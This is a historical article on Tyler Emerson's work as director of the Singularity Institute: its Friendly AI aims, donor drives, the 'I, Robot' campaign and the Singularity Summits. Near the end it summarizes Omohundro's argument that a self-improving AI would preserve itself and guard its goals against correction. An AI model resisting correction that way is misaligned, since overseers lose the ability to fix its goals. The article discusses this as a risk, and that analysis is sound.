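# Tyler Emerson's career before, during and after the Singularity Institute

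## The institute in early 2004 and Emerson's appointment

Tyler Emerson was the executive director of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) from March 2004 until early 2009. The institute, which has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013, was a small American nonprofit whose staff worried, when few scientists did, about what would happen if people built an AI smarter than themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the institute in 2000, supplied most of its ideas.

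According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which Issa Rice began, the institute under Emerson moved from Georgia to the San Francisco Bay Area, gained the investor Peter Thiel as a donor and started the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on AI and the future that ran from 2006 to 2012. The page's list of gaps still to fill includes the question "who is Tyler Emerson?" The answer has to come mostly from mailing-list posts and press releases, several of which Emerson wrote or sent out himself.

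### What the institute wanted to build

The institute defined the singularity as "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence" in its first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), which Emerson sent out on May 18 of that year. He posted it to SL4 (short for "Shock Level Four"), the public mailing list where the institute's staff and supporters talked. The bulletin listed AI as one of five routes to a singularity, along with direct links between brains and computers, biological augmentation of the brain, genetic engineering, and brain scans detailed enough for a computer to emulate the brain.

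Other people used the word "singularity" more loosely than the institute did. A press release that Emerson forwarded to SL4 in *Technological Acceleration* (2003) described a singularity as a change so great that nobody can understand it before it occurs. The institute defined it as one event, the arrival of a mind more intelligent than ours, and did not specify how comprehensible the aftermath would be.

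The institute's plans depended on a seed AI, an AI designed to improve its own design. Programmers write the first version. If that version is good enough at designing AI, it finds changes that make it more intelligent. The improved version is a better designer, so it can find changes that its predecessor would have missed. If each round gains enough to make the next one possible, machine intelligence would climb very fast, a climb known as the intelligence explosion. But the process stalls early if each improvement is sufficiently harder to find than the last.

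According to *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's copy of the Wikipedia article on the institute as it then stood, Yudkowsky and his co-founder Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, both thought a seed AI was possible within a few decades, given enough effort and money. The article calls this thesis controversial. It also summarizes a talk that Yudkowsky gave in 2003 at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group in Palo Alto. In the talk, he described intelligence building on intelligence as a new source of order, distinct from biological evolution. He treated humans as an in-between case, since evolution made their minds, which could now make other minds.

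The institute used the term "Friendly AI" for an AI whose goals stay good for humanity as it becomes more capable. Yudkowsky made the case for working on it in *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length text he published in June 2001. He argued that an AI would have no complex tendencies except the ones its programmers had painstakingly put in. By this reasoning, a machine would not be arrogant or competitive merely because people are, but it would also lack empathy unless its programmers put it in. If the AI could rewrite itself, its good goals would also have to survive the revisions.

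Yudkowsky wanted a Friendly AI to be able to improve morally, to the level of figures such as Gandhi or beyond, rather than keep its programmers' moral opinions fixed. In a question-and-answer piece in the May 2004 bulletin, he pointed out that ordinary people can recognize Gandhi as better than they are, and not just as a man with odd goals. He concluded that people share a frame in which moral improvement makes sense even to those who have not achieved it. How to turn this into a working design remained unsolved.

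In 2004 the institute therefore planned to work on theory first and programming afterwards. It stated in the bulletin that it would not start a project with major potential for existential risk until somebody had proved that the net result would be good for all of humanity. As of May 2004 the institute considered its framework for the seed AI "close to completion", but much work remained on the theory of Friendliness. It had nonetheless begun to look for programmers and had two confirmed team members, one of them Yudkowsky.

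In the bulletin, the institute also explained why it chose AI over the other routes. It argued that a small or medium-sized organization could do more to advance AI than brain implants, and that AI would probably come first anyway. It concluded that the way to speed up the singularity was to speed up AI, and that work on Friendly AI was needed to keep it safe. The institute wanted to do both, but the two aims fit together well only if the proof comes soon, or at least before another group builds a seed AI without one. Optimism about the framework made that easier to believe than it should have been. Timelines doesn't list a start to the seed AI project in any of Emerson's years as director.

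### The first four years

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel) incorporated the institute in Georgia on July 27, 2000. Timelines takes the date and the three names from the institute's "about" page. The 2005 article puts the founding on July 22 and leaves out Sabine Atkins, but the institute's page is the better source. Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins had met on the Extropy chat list, a forum for people who hoped for radical technological change. They set up the institute in Atlanta, though it existed mostly online.

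On its early tax forms, the institute stated that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The word "Friendly" was less important at the start than it was by 2004. Yudkowsky had spent the late 1990s writing about how to build a superhuman AI and bring about the singularity. According to the dates in Timelines, he did not realize until some time between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. The policy of proof before programming was part of this later view.

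In April 2001 Yudkowsky announced in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* (2001) that donors could now deduct their gifts. The institute published *General Intelligence and Seed AI* in May and *Creating Friendly AI* in June, together with a set of guidelines modeled on the Foresight Institute's rules for safe nanotechnology. In July it launched Flare, an open-source programming language it had specified with seed AI in mind. In practice, that effort lasted less than a year. According to the *Yudkowsky* article, the institute's analysts decided that inventing a language to solve the problem of AI only showed ignorance of the underlying theory. Yudkowsky returned to theory and in April 2002 released a draft of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, the paper that the 2004 framework grew out of.

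Sources differ on how well the institute was doing by then. According to the 2005 article, 2002 was its best year yet and funding had doubled every year since the founding. But late in 2002 Yudkowsky had to write *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, an appeal to readers to pay for his own post, which he signed "(Still a) Research Fellow". Both accounts can be true, because a very small sum is still small after doubling. The appeal is stronger evidence, since Yudkowsky wrote it at the time and had no reason to make the institute look poorer than it was. It also shows that the institute's only researcher was announcing its tax status and raising money for his own salary.

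### Emerson before March 2004

Emerson's career can be traced back to the summer of 2003, but no public source covers his education or any earlier work. He was then with the Institute for Accelerating Change (IAC), an educational nonprofit in Los Angeles led by the futurist John Smart, which was preparing a conference at Stanford University for September 12 to 14. The IAC's *ACC2003 Announcement*, which offered an early price until August 4, lists Emerson as the public relations contact. By mid-August, Tom Bresnahan was handling the press, and by early September Emerson had become the IAC's vice president.

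The title comes from a press release that Emerson posted to SL4 in *The World's First Singularity Conference* (2003). The industry news site Nanotechnology Now published the same release as *Emerging Community Asks Big Questions About Accelerating Change* (2003), so the title does not rest on his word alone. The release quotes Emerson on the conference dinner. Guests were to sit eight to a table, each table with one question about the effects of accelerating technology, chosen from a list of twenty or thirty, and volunteers would then report to the whole room. Emerson liked the mix of small-group brainstorming and large-group presentation, and said, "To be honest, every event should have such a dinner."

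The event was large for a new organization. The organizers planned for 300 participants, had 24 speakers and charged $395 for a regular ticket. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, was to appear through a telepresence lectern and debate his "law of accelerating returns" with two critics, the biologist Michael Denton and the innovation theorist Ilkka Tuomi. Other speakers included K. Eric Drexler, who wrote *Engines of Creation*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute.

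The *Yudkowsky* article gives Emerson a larger role than the press material does, saying that he co-organized the conference with Smart. A vice president who handled publicity and spoke for the dinner could fairly be described that way, though no program or staff list from 2003 shows how the two men divided the work. The article names the organizer as the Acceleration Studies Foundation, but Smart's group took that name only later. The Acceleration Studies Foundation's *Accelerating Times* (2005) told readers of the change in February 2005.

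Bostrom, Peterson and Kurzweil, all on the 2003 program, joined the Singularity Institute's advisory board before the end of 2004. No source records who approached whom. Emerson may have recruited them through his contacts, but Yudkowsky had his own connection with Foresight, where he had spoken.

No source records how Emerson came to the institute, but it was most likely through the SL4 list. Yudkowsky had posted an update there on April 30, 2003, discussing the institute's need for an executive director and for "extremely bright programmers". Less than four months later, Emerson advertised his conference on the same list, and he soon offered its readers $50 off the ticket.

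### The appointment

The institute announced Emerson as executive director on March 4, 2004. According to the bulletin, he would be "responsible for guiding the Institute", with a focus on nonprofit management, marketing, relationship fundraising (raising money by cultivating donors over time), leadership and planning, but not research. He was to build a larger and more cohesive community with the resources to develop Friendly AI. The bulletin describes somebody hired to find people and money for work that Yudkowsky would do, which fits what is known of Emerson's months at the IAC, where he had promoted and helped to stage an event. The bulletin went out over Emerson's own name, so its description of the job is at least partly his own.

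The *Yudkowsky* article dates the hiring to March 11, and Timelines places the announcement at some point from March 4 to March 11. Emerson may have started work a week after the announcement, but no source confirms this. March 4 is better supported because the institute itself gave that date ten weeks later.

Emerson was very probably the first person to hold the post. Yudkowsky was still discussing the need for a director in April 2003, no source names an earlier one, and the list of directors' and presidents' terms in Timelines begins with Emerson. According to the 2005 article, he was the institute's second full-time employee, presumably after Yudkowsky. Someone could have held the title unpaid or part-time in the early years, but that person would have left some trace in the institute's news pages, which Rice searched for the chronology.

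A second appointment followed within weeks, when Emerson announced on SL4 on April 7 that Michael Anissimov, an active volunteer for two years, would be advocacy director. Anissimov was to work part-time, representing the institute at conferences and writing for a wider audience.

### Money and people in the spring of 2004

The May bulletin listed everyone the institute was thanking for gifts in March and April, with the amounts. The list shows what Emerson had taken charge of.

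| Kind of gift | Donors | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Major contributions | 2 | $8,200 |
| Other single gifts | 2 | $400 |
| Monthly pledges | 5 | $280 a month |

If all five people with monthly pledges paid in both months, the total is $9,160 from nine donors. Edwin Evans gave $7,000, about three quarters of it. Without his gift, the institute, which had two full-time employees, would have received $2,160 over the two months. The monthly pledges would have brought in only $3,360 over a full year, more than half of it from Jason Joachim. The list may not be complete, and it doesn't show whether the Atkinses, whose money had started the institute, were still paying some of the bills.

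Volunteers did much of the work. They met every Sunday evening in an online chat room to plan, and the institute thanked nine of them by name in the bulletin, including Anissimov. The warmest thanks went to Christian Rovner, the volunteer coordinator since 2002, for eight straight weeks of progress.

The same issue opened with appeals for two campaigns. One sought $10,000 from ordinary donors, which larger donors would match, to pay Yudkowsky what the institute called a subsistence salary. The $10,000 alone was more than the total of all donations listed for March and April.

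## Campaigns, fundraising and the move to Silicon Valley, 2004 to early 2006

Emerson planned to send the bulletin out every other month. In the first issue, he asked readers for money, programmers, writers, web designers and criticism. He also passed on a maxim from W. Clement Stone, an insurance magnate who wrote self-help books, that if you tell everyone what you want to do, somebody will want to help. The bulletin may not have lasted long. According to *Yudkowsky*, the 2005 copy of the institute's Wikipedia article, the institute began a quarterly newsletter called the *Singularity Update* in December 2004. The newsletter probably replaced the bulletin.

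The institute could barely pay one researcher, so it had to recruit from among its supporters. Some volunteers took formal roles, as Anissimov had in April when he became advocacy director. Michael Roy Ames, one of the nine volunteers the institute thanked in May, set up a Canadian branch that year so that Canadian donors could get tax relief. On June 1 the institute named Michael Wilson, a British software engineer, as its second researcher after Yudkowsky. He was very likely the Michael Wilson who had given $200 in the spring.

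### "3 Laws Unsafe"

The volunteers' most urgent job that spring was to build a website tied to the film *I, Robot*, which 20th Century Fox was to release on July 16. The film starred Will Smith and took its title from Isaac Asimov's book of robot stories. The institute wanted to use it to get people thinking about how to make an AI moral. *3 Laws Unsafe* (2004), a blog's copy of the institute's call for help, is dated May 10, so the volunteers had about nine weeks. Emerson was looking for designers who could build the site as a blog, for writers, and for promoters who could get it ranked high in search results for words related to the film.

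Asimov's robots obey three laws. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two.

Asimov got many of his plots from the ways these laws fail. The science writer Alan S. Brown (2012) retells one of them, "Runaround", in *Asimov's Robots Live On Twenty Years After His Death*, where he calls it "Roundabout". A robot is following an order that leads it into danger. When it gets close, the Third Law makes it retreat, and once it is safe, the Second Law makes it advance again. This loop continues until the hero puts himself in danger, which triggers the First Law and frees the robot. The institute described its campaign as continuing Asimov's tradition of taking the laws apart.

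Anissimov thought the laws had a deeper problem than a bad balance between them. According to an entry from his website, which the same blog copied as *Asimov Laws* (2004), the laws look simple only because humans already know what terms like "harm" and "human being" mean. The laws contain none of that knowledge, so a programmer would have to put all of it into the machine. In a 2004 essay that Brown quotes, Anissimov wrote that "it's not so straightforward to convert a set of statements into a mind" that believes them. A robot that did not understand the reason for a law could misapply it in a complicated situation. A robot that reprogrammed itself could also change the law in unexpected ways. This was a serious problem for the institute's own seed AI, which was supposed to rewrite itself repeatedly.

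The entry also objects to the laws as "adversarial". They assume that making an AI friendly is like forcing a human to be friendly, and they leave no room for an AI that becomes a moral agent in its own right, perhaps a kinder one than we are. Anissimov wanted people to build an AI that cared about humanity in the first place.

The case against the laws is strong, but part of it also applies to the institute's alternative, because "humane" is at least as hard to turn into code as "harm". In the press release, *Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign* (2004), Emerson called the film "a wonderful chance to engage more people" on the perils and promise of strong AI, meaning AI with general intelligence like a human's. He described the constraints in the film as "extremely dangerous and excessively lacking as an approach to moral AI", and said the institute had a "detailed approach"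 that used advanced technical research to create a mind "humane in nature". But the institute could not yet say how to build such a mind. Two months earlier, Emerson had told readers of the bulletin that a great deal of work on the theory remained.

Emerson posted the release to SL4 and the Extropy chat list in the same second on the afternoon of July 15, the day before the film opened. The *Yudkowsky* article dates the site's launch to July 14, and the site may well have gone up a day before he announced it. The release listed plans for articles by several authors, a weekly poll, a blog about the film and the laws, a free newsletter and a reading list on AI, accelerating change, cognitive science and nanotechnology. It described all of these in the future tense, so it does not show which were available on the first day.

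Emerson's campaign reached a much larger audience on July 16, when the blog Boing Boing ran a short item in his words. It ended with the question of whether the Three Laws were "truly reasonable" as a guide for future AI. A user called "tyleremerson" also submitted nearly the same text to Slashdot, a technology news site where readers send in stories. The editors combined it with a film review by another reader, Rob Carr, and published the two as *I, Robot Hits the Theaters* (2004). Emerson used Boing Boing again in May 2007 to publicize a $400,000 matching drive, in a post titled *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007).

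The Slashdot story drew 639 comments. Many were about the film, but some readers took up Emerson's question. One supported the campaign's premise, having seen films, television shows and real people treat the Three Laws as actual laws. Another thought the main problem was that nobody could implement the laws, because a robot would have to judge in every new situation whether an act would hurt somebody, which people can't do either. A third worried that a programming error could flip the sign on the rule against harming humans, making the robot try to kill as many people as it could. A reader who had worked for an industrial robot company said that the Second and Third Laws trade places in practice, because people so often give a robot orders that would make it damage itself.

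One commenter complained that the site glossed over the fact that Asimov's robots have the laws hard-wired into their brains, which would make them harder to reprogram. This is a fair point about a robot that keeps its original brain, but hard-wiring would do little to constrain a seed AI, which could design a successor without it.

The *Yudkowsky* article calls the site a success because people discussed it widely and Slashdot linked to it. But Slashdot did so because Emerson had submitted the story, and no source gives the number of visitors, subscribers or donors. Brown's use of Anissimov's essay eight years later is better evidence that some of the argument lasted, although Brown does not say where the essay first appeared.

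### Paying for Yudkowsky's research

The $10,000 appeal for Yudkowsky's salary was called the "Challenge Grant Challenge" because it had two stages. Emerson first had to find major donors who would together pledge $10,000. A 90-day drive would then begin, in which those donors matched other people's gifts, so full success would raise $20,000. When the bulletin went out, he had one pledge, $2,000 from Jason Joachim, who was already the largest monthly donor.

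The drive did better than that, if the Wikipedia article *Yudkowsky* is right. The article reports that a "Fellowship Challenge Grant" raised $35,000 in three months, from July to October 2004. That fits the 90 days Emerson had announced, so this was almost certainly the same drive with bigger pledges. The article doesn't specify whether the $35,000 includes the matching money. If it does, and the match was one to one, ordinary donors gave about $17,500, still well above the original target.

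The figure has weak support. A later copy of the same Wikipedia article, *Singularity Institute*, which a blogger saved in 2011, repeats it without citing a source. Timelines, which relies on the institute's news page for much of this period, has no entry for the drive. The number is plausible, and an institute supporter may have added it to Wikipedia from direct knowledge, but no notice from the institute confirms it.

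The money was for Yudkowsky's work on the theory of Friendly AI. Around May 2004 he had written "Collective Volition", which the institute announced on its website in August, during the drive. "Collective Volition" proposed that an AI should study what people do and work out what they truly want. In 2005 he wrote chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković and published in 2008.

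As the drive was ending, the institute also recruited some better-known people as advisers. It announced an advisory board on October 14, 2004, with Bostrom and Christine Peterson as the first two members. Ray Kurzweil and Aubrey de Grey, who studied how to stop aging, joined before the end of the year.

### The move to California

The institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area on February 2, 2005, a date that Timelines takes from the institute's news page. According to *Yudkowsky*, Emerson settled in Sunnyvale and Yudkowsky in neighboring Santa Clara. The article says the institute chose the area because dozens of its donors and supporters already lived nearby. Anissimov followed in August, when the institute hired him full-time. By the end of that month, Emerson was signing his messages with a Palo Alto post office box.

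No source says who proposed the move. Emerson had good reason to want it, since his job was to raise money by getting to know donors, and he had already helped stage a conference at Stanford. He may never have lived in Atlanta. In the May 2004 bulletin he gave a phone number with a southwestern Missouri area code, while the institute's number had an Atlanta one. This is weak evidence, because people keep their numbers when they move. Yudkowsky had to relocate too, so the decision was probably joint.

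The institute was more visible in 2005 than when it was based in Georgia. Its people gave talks on AI and existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) at Stanford, a life-extension conference and a Terasem Foundation event. That July it also sponsored TransVision, the World Transhumanist Association's yearly conference, in Caracas, as it had in Toronto the summer before.

### Kurzweil's book and Thiel's match

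Kurzweil, a member of the advisory board, helped with fundraising in the summer of 2005. His book *The Singularity Is Near* was due out on September 22, and on August 30 Emerson (2005), in *Ray Kurzweil's The Singularity Is Near*, offered SL4 readers a signed advance copy for a gift of $200 or more. Monthly donors could have one right away if they gave at least $30 a month toward the $200. Kurzweil promised to give $200 for each of the first five people who gave that amount, up to $1,000 in total. It is unknown how many people accepted the offer.

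The offer probably mattered more for the audience than for the money. Kurzweil was a bestselling author, and Emerson could quote Bill Gates's praise for the book. But the excerpt Emerson sent out defined the singularity as a future period of very rapid technological change, which was not the institute's definition. A reader who expects technology in general to speed up has no particular reason to pay for research on the goals of one AI.

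By then, Emerson's description of the institute was also closer to what it was doing. In May 2004 he had called an "upcoming software development project" the centerpiece of its work. In the book offer he called the institute a "nonprofit research think tank and public interest institute" that also aimed to broaden public discussion of beneficial AI.

A much larger drive began on December 20, 2005. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal who then ran the investment firm Clarium Capital, agreed to match other people's donations up to $100,000. Timelines cites the institute's page for the drive, the "2006 $100,000 Singularity Challenge", and records that donors had reached the full amount when it closed on February 19, 2006. Wikipedia calls it a $200,000 drive, which counts both Thiel's match and the donations he matched.

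In two months, donors other than Thiel gave $100,000, ten times what Emerson had asked ordinary donors for in the spring of 2004. According to Wikipedia, the institute said it would use the money to hire more full-time staff, add a second full-time research fellow and organize the Singularity Summit at Stanford. Thiel joined the advisory board on February 13, six days before the drive ended. The drive was the most consequential event of Emerson's first two years because Thiel, and later his foundation, remained important donors until 2015.

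### Who brought in Thiel

The blog Fight Aging!, which covers efforts to extend healthy life, gave Emerson much of the credit for the institute's growth. In an April 2006 post, *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, the blogger wrote that the institute had grown from a "force-of-will personal venture" into a professional advocacy group since Emerson "took the reins", culminating in winning Thiel "as an advisor and patron". The blogger thought Thiel's name would carry great weight with wealthy people, and advised readers who wanted to succeed in advocacy to watch how the institute worked.

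Emerson emailed a correction, which the blogger added to the post. He pointed out that the coming summit was a Stanford event and that the institute was only one of its co-sponsors. He also wrote that Thiel had joined "in part" because the institute's aims, and above all Yudkowsky's research, had greatly impressed him. He added that the post could wrongly give the impression that Emerson was "solely responsible".

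Emerson was in a position to know, and he is more believable because he was crediting someone else. Still, a director who raises money for a researcher has a reason to say that the research attracts donors. He also denied only that he had done it alone, and the words "in part" leave room for other causes, possibly including his own efforts. Neither Emerson nor the blogger described how Thiel first heard of the institute, who asked him for money or who proposed the match. Thiel was probably interested in the ideas first, and Emerson had by then built an organization that could run a matching drive and spend the proceeds. By April the two men were working together in public, since a notice on SL4, *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, named both as moderators of the summit.

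Emerson had not been satisfied with the money. Under the same post on Fight Aging! he had a long exchange with a commenter called Kip, who found it odd that the institute's members said they feared the singularity would be a disaster, yet seemed determined to make it happen. Kip asked why they wouldn't try to delay it, even for a day, if it was more likely to go badly than well.

Emerson replied that the institute wanted to find out whether Friendly AI was possible, and would build it only if research showed it was. To do this it had to "hire and fund extremely gifted researchers". He admitted that he leaned toward thinking the intelligence explosion would not turn out well. "I dislike this answer," he wrote, and he also disliked the lack of funding and of good people working on the problem. He thought someone would probably build a self-improving AI one day in any case, and that more money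 and more researchers would improve the odds of a good outcome.

That is a good reason to pay for research on Friendly AI, but not to speed up AI. Kip had quoted the institute's website, which gave its mission as "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity". Emerson answered that some of the site was four or five years out of date. This only partly answered Kip, because the bulletin Emerson himself had sent out less than two years earlier also said that the way to accelerate the singularity was to accelerate AI.

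## The Singularity Summits and Emerson's public views, 2006 to 2008

The first Singularity Summit was held on Saturday, May 13, 2006, in Stanford's Memorial Auditorium, with free admission. The press release, *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, lists Emerson as the first of three media contacts and gives his phone number for further information. He publicized the event again on April 28 in Boing Boing's *Singularity conference at Stanford on May 13*, a short post with his list of speakers. MIRI's web page *Singularity Summit*, which lists recordings from all seven summits, shows that Emerson introduced the day with Thiel and Todd Davies. Davies was associate director of Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, which hosted the event.

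Kurzweil, Drexler, Bostrom and Peterson had also been on the program of the conference Emerson helped to stage at Stanford in 2003, and John Smart, who had led that event, spoke at the summit as well. But the summit also had speakers from outside that circle. The environmental writer Bill McKibben gave a talk titled "Being good enough". Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, discussed how likely a network of "superminds" was to eclipse or absorb humanity. He said that the singularity raised profound questions even if it seemed "wild", and that it would be "hugely irresponsible" for scientists not to study them. Emerson included the remark in the next year's news release.

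### San Francisco, 2007

In 2007 the summit grew to two days, September 8 and 9, and moved to the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco. The institute was now the organizer, with Emerson as chair and only press contact, and Thiel as master of ceremonies. Emerson (2007), in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, offered SL4 readers tickets for $50, including two lunches and a reception. He wrote that an event like this would normally cost hundreds of dollars, and that the institute had kept the price low to attract a large audience. About 600 people came, according to the science correspondent of *Reason* magazine, Ronald Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*

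The speakers disagreed on basic points. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, doubted that progress in general was accelerating, since world economic output had grown at a fairly steady 1.6 percent a year for a century. Kurzweil, who took part by video link, answered that his forecasts were mainly about information technology, and that output figures don't fully measure improvements in products. Peter Voss, who ran an AI company, expected AI "almost certainly in less than 10 years". J. Storrs Hall discussed Asimov's laws, the subject of the institute's 2004 campaign, and argued that programmers should give an AI something like a conscience rather than fixed rules, which it could later rewrite.

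Yudkowsky used part of his time to sort out the word "singularity", which the institute's own publicity had muddled. He distinguished three schools of thought:

- The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge held that nobody can foresee what happens after minds greater than ours arrive.
- Kurzweil expected information technology to keep accelerating until people merged with it.
- The mathematician I. J. Good had described the intelligence explosion, the idea behind the institute's plans for a seed AI.

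Yudkowsky said that the three ideas support one another but that none requires the others. This let Emerson put Kurzweil and Yudkowsky on the same stage without pretending they meant the same thing.

Bailey was partly persuaded. He thought governments could not permanently stop people from building dangerous AIs in secret, and wrote that if so, "we should all hope for and support" the institute's efforts to build a friendly one first. This endorsement in a national magazine was valuable to a charity that three years earlier had been thanking donors for gifts of $200.

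### San Jose, 2008

The third summit was held on a single day, October 25, 2008, at the Montgomery Theater in San Jose. Bruce Klein, the institute's director of outreach, announced it on SL4 in *Singularity Summit 2008 (registration open)* (2008), which limited attendance to 500 people and listed Emerson as "Curator" and contact. In *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that earlier summits had been "media successes" but had not raised much money, so Emerson and others were "trying it a little differently", with paid registration and many short talks.

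Yudkowsky's readers could easily have taken this to mean that all the earlier summits were free, and *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor's review of the institute's tax filings, makes that mistake. Tickets to the 2007 summit cost $50. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post put the ticket income at $50,000, but that would mean 1,000 tickets, well above Bailey's count of the audience, so the true figure may be nearer $30,000. The tax review gives the cost of the summit as $101,577, so by either estimate tickets covered no more than half of it. The same commenter wrote that the free Stanford summit had cost $110,000, and that the institute and sponsors had paid all of it.

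For 2008 the organizers also used matching donations, Emerson's favorite fundraising device. Another comment under the post said that donors, including Thiel, would add two dollars for every dollar of registration. *SIAI* records that the summit first made a surplus in 2010, after Emerson had left.

The 2008 program was the broadest so far. Vinge opened it in conversation with Bob Pisani, a correspondent for the financial news network CNBC. Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer, gave a keynote. The investor Esther Dyson talked about personal genomics, and Kurzweil debated the science journalist John Horgan. MIRI's list of recordings for that year has no session under Emerson's name.

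He was still central to organizing the summit. The IBM researcher Dharmendra Modha (2008), in *Singularity Summit 2008*, called the meeting "beautifully organized and run" by Emerson, Susan Fonseca-Klein, Bruce Klein, Jonas Lamis, Gyale Young and other volunteers. When the videos came out the following February, Modha (2009), in *Videos from Singularity Summit 2008*, credited the first four again. Both lists are alphabetical, so Emerson's place at the top is not evidence of rank. His title and his listing as the contact on the press release are better evidence that he was in charge.

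At least one person in the audience left convinced. The blog post *The singularity will go mainstream* (2008), which they wrote the next day, predicted that leaving the singularity out of a long-term business plan would increasingly look like "a sign of incompetence".

Some of the institute's supporters were less sure that the summits served its purpose. Joshua Fox (2013), in *The Singularity Wars*, described them as the institute's main public relations tool, a way to have famous people vouch for its seriousness by appearing on stage. He also thought they had always been off-topic, because the speakers talked about whatever interested them and even the institute's own people often strayed from the intelligence explosion. The 2008 program supports his view that they were off-topic. But a program limited to Friendly AI would be unlikely to have attracted Intel's chief technology officer or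 CNBC, and in 2008 very few people could have spoken at such an event.

### Who started the summit

The accounts of the summit's origin differ, and Emerson himself gave two of them.

| Date | Source | Who started or organized it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2006 | Emerson's email to Fight Aging! | Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, with co-sponsors |
| August 2007 | News release from Emerson | Emerson |
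| August 2008 | Press release posted by Klein | Emerson, Kurzweil and Thiel |
| 2011 | *SIAI* | The institute, with Kurzweil and Thiel |
| 2013 | Fox | The institute, with Kurzweil |
| 2013 or later | MIRI | The institute, Kurzweil and Thiel |

Another version, now in wide circulation, names Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Thiel.

Much of this can be reconciled. Emerson ran the institute, so an account that credits the institute and one that credits Emerson can describe the same work. In 2006, Kurzweil gave the keynote and Thiel moderated, and Kurzweil's website and Thiel's investment firm were co-sponsors. It is unknown whether either man helped think up the event. The 2008 release was meant to sell tickets, and the word "founded" may have been partly a courtesy to the summit's two best-known backers. The release also described Emerson generously, as a "long-term philanthropy executive", when his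 known career in nonprofits was five years old.

Emerson's own two statements are harder to reconcile. In 2006 he wrote that the summit "isn't an SIAI event". Sixteen months later he said that discussion of AI had to expand, "which is why I have created the summit". He may have meant only the 2007 summit, which had no university host. But even in 2006 he conceded that it was "partially accurate" to call the institute the principal driving force. The phone number on the Stanford press release also suggests that the institute had a leading role, as does the commenter's claim that the institute and sponsors had paid for everything. Most likely Stanford's program was the formal host, and Emerson and the institute did a large share of the organizing. He had good reason to emphasize the university's role in 2006, because its name made an odd subject respectable.

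The account that credits Yudkowsky instead of Emerson with organizing the summit has the least evidence. Yudkowsky co-founded the institute, posted the 2006 release and spoke at the summit, but nothing from these years shows him organizing it. In his 2008 announcement, he described Emerson and others as the people deciding how to run it.

### Emerson's views on the risk

Emerson gave his fullest public account of his views on AI in his April 2006 exchange with Kip on Fight Aging!, where he said that research must first show whether Friendly AI could work and that he leaned toward expecting a bad outcome. In a signed comment, he also wrote that he would have "nothing but contempt" for the shortage of money and talent, but that he didn't understand the situation well enough for "that kind of conviction". This is unusual for a fundraiser to write, and it makes the rest of the comment more believable.

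He also told Kip that he thought the institute should keep asking what would best "minimize net existential risk", settle on a tentative answer and act on it. He applied this to the old web pages Kip had complained about, which he hoped to update after the summit, but only if nothing else was a better use of the time.

Kip had quoted several passages from those pages, including the question "Why is the Singularity worth doing?" and the statement that "someone has to do it". Emerson suggested that the institute's purpose would be clearer if Kip replaced "singularity" with "Friendly AI". Kip replied that this would leave the passages just as unconditional. He was right, because saying that someone has to build a Friendly AI still skips the question of whether anybody can.

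The institute's newer documents partly support Emerson's defense that the pages were old. The press release for the Stanford summit, from the same month, gives the institute's main goal as making sure that people create beneficial AI, and does not list hastening the singularity among its aims. According to Timelines, the institute changed the mission on its tax form in 2007 to developing "safe, stable and self-modifying" AI with general intelligence and building a community of researchers. Yet neither document contains the condition Emerson had stressed to Kip, that the institute would build such an AI only if research showed it could be safe. The institute had promised something similar in its 2004 bulletin.

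Emerson's colleague Ben Goertzel, who became the institute's director of research in 2007, sounded less cautious. He gave a talk at that year's summit titled "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity – If We Really, Really Try".

Kip's last argument was that one person's effort to hasten or delay the singularity was as pointless as voting. Kip did not vote, reasoning that one vote never decides a presidential election. Kip thought the effort would be different for somebody like Bill Gates. Emerson thanked Kip and ended the discussion.

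He had a better answer by August 2007, when he said in the news release that "only a small group of scientists are aware of the central issues". One more good researcher might matter in a field of a few dozen, unlike one vote among a hundred million, which almost never does. A single donor might matter too, because the institute was so small that one rich supporter could pay for much of its work, as Thiel was already doing.

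In the same release, Emerson said that people were in "a crucial window of opportunity", with "temporary but powerful leverage to influence the outcome". He did not say how long the window would stay open or what would close it. An argument by one of his speakers, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, suggests a possible reason it would close. According to Bailey, Omohundro argued that a self-improving AI would be driven to use resources efficiently, preserve itself, acquire more resources and find creative new ways of meeting its goals. Preserving itself would include protecting those goals from change. If that is correct, people can choose an AI's goals before it becomes powerful but may be unable to correct them later, so the time to influence the outcome is limited. The argument doesn't show that the window had opened by 2007, or that a small institute could do much with it.

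### Donors, pay and Kurzweil's seat on the board

Three people gave the institute a total of $323,000 in 2007, according to *SIAI*. Thiel gave $125,000, Robert F. Zahra Jr. $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. Some of this may have come through the $400,000 matching drive that Emerson had publicized in May. The institute had listed gifts of about $9,000 for the two months covered by his first bulletin.

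The money paid for a larger organization. In 2007 the institute started an outreach blog and an interview series, and put an introductory video on YouTube. By January 2008 it had nine people in named posts and about $569,000 in hand, and planned to spend $391,000, nearly half of it on research. But it still depended heavily on a few people. The tax review found that most of the revenue came from large gifts, not from the broad base of small donors its author had expected. In 2008, for the only time between 2002 and 2009, the institute spent more than it took in, using up some of the surplus from 2007.

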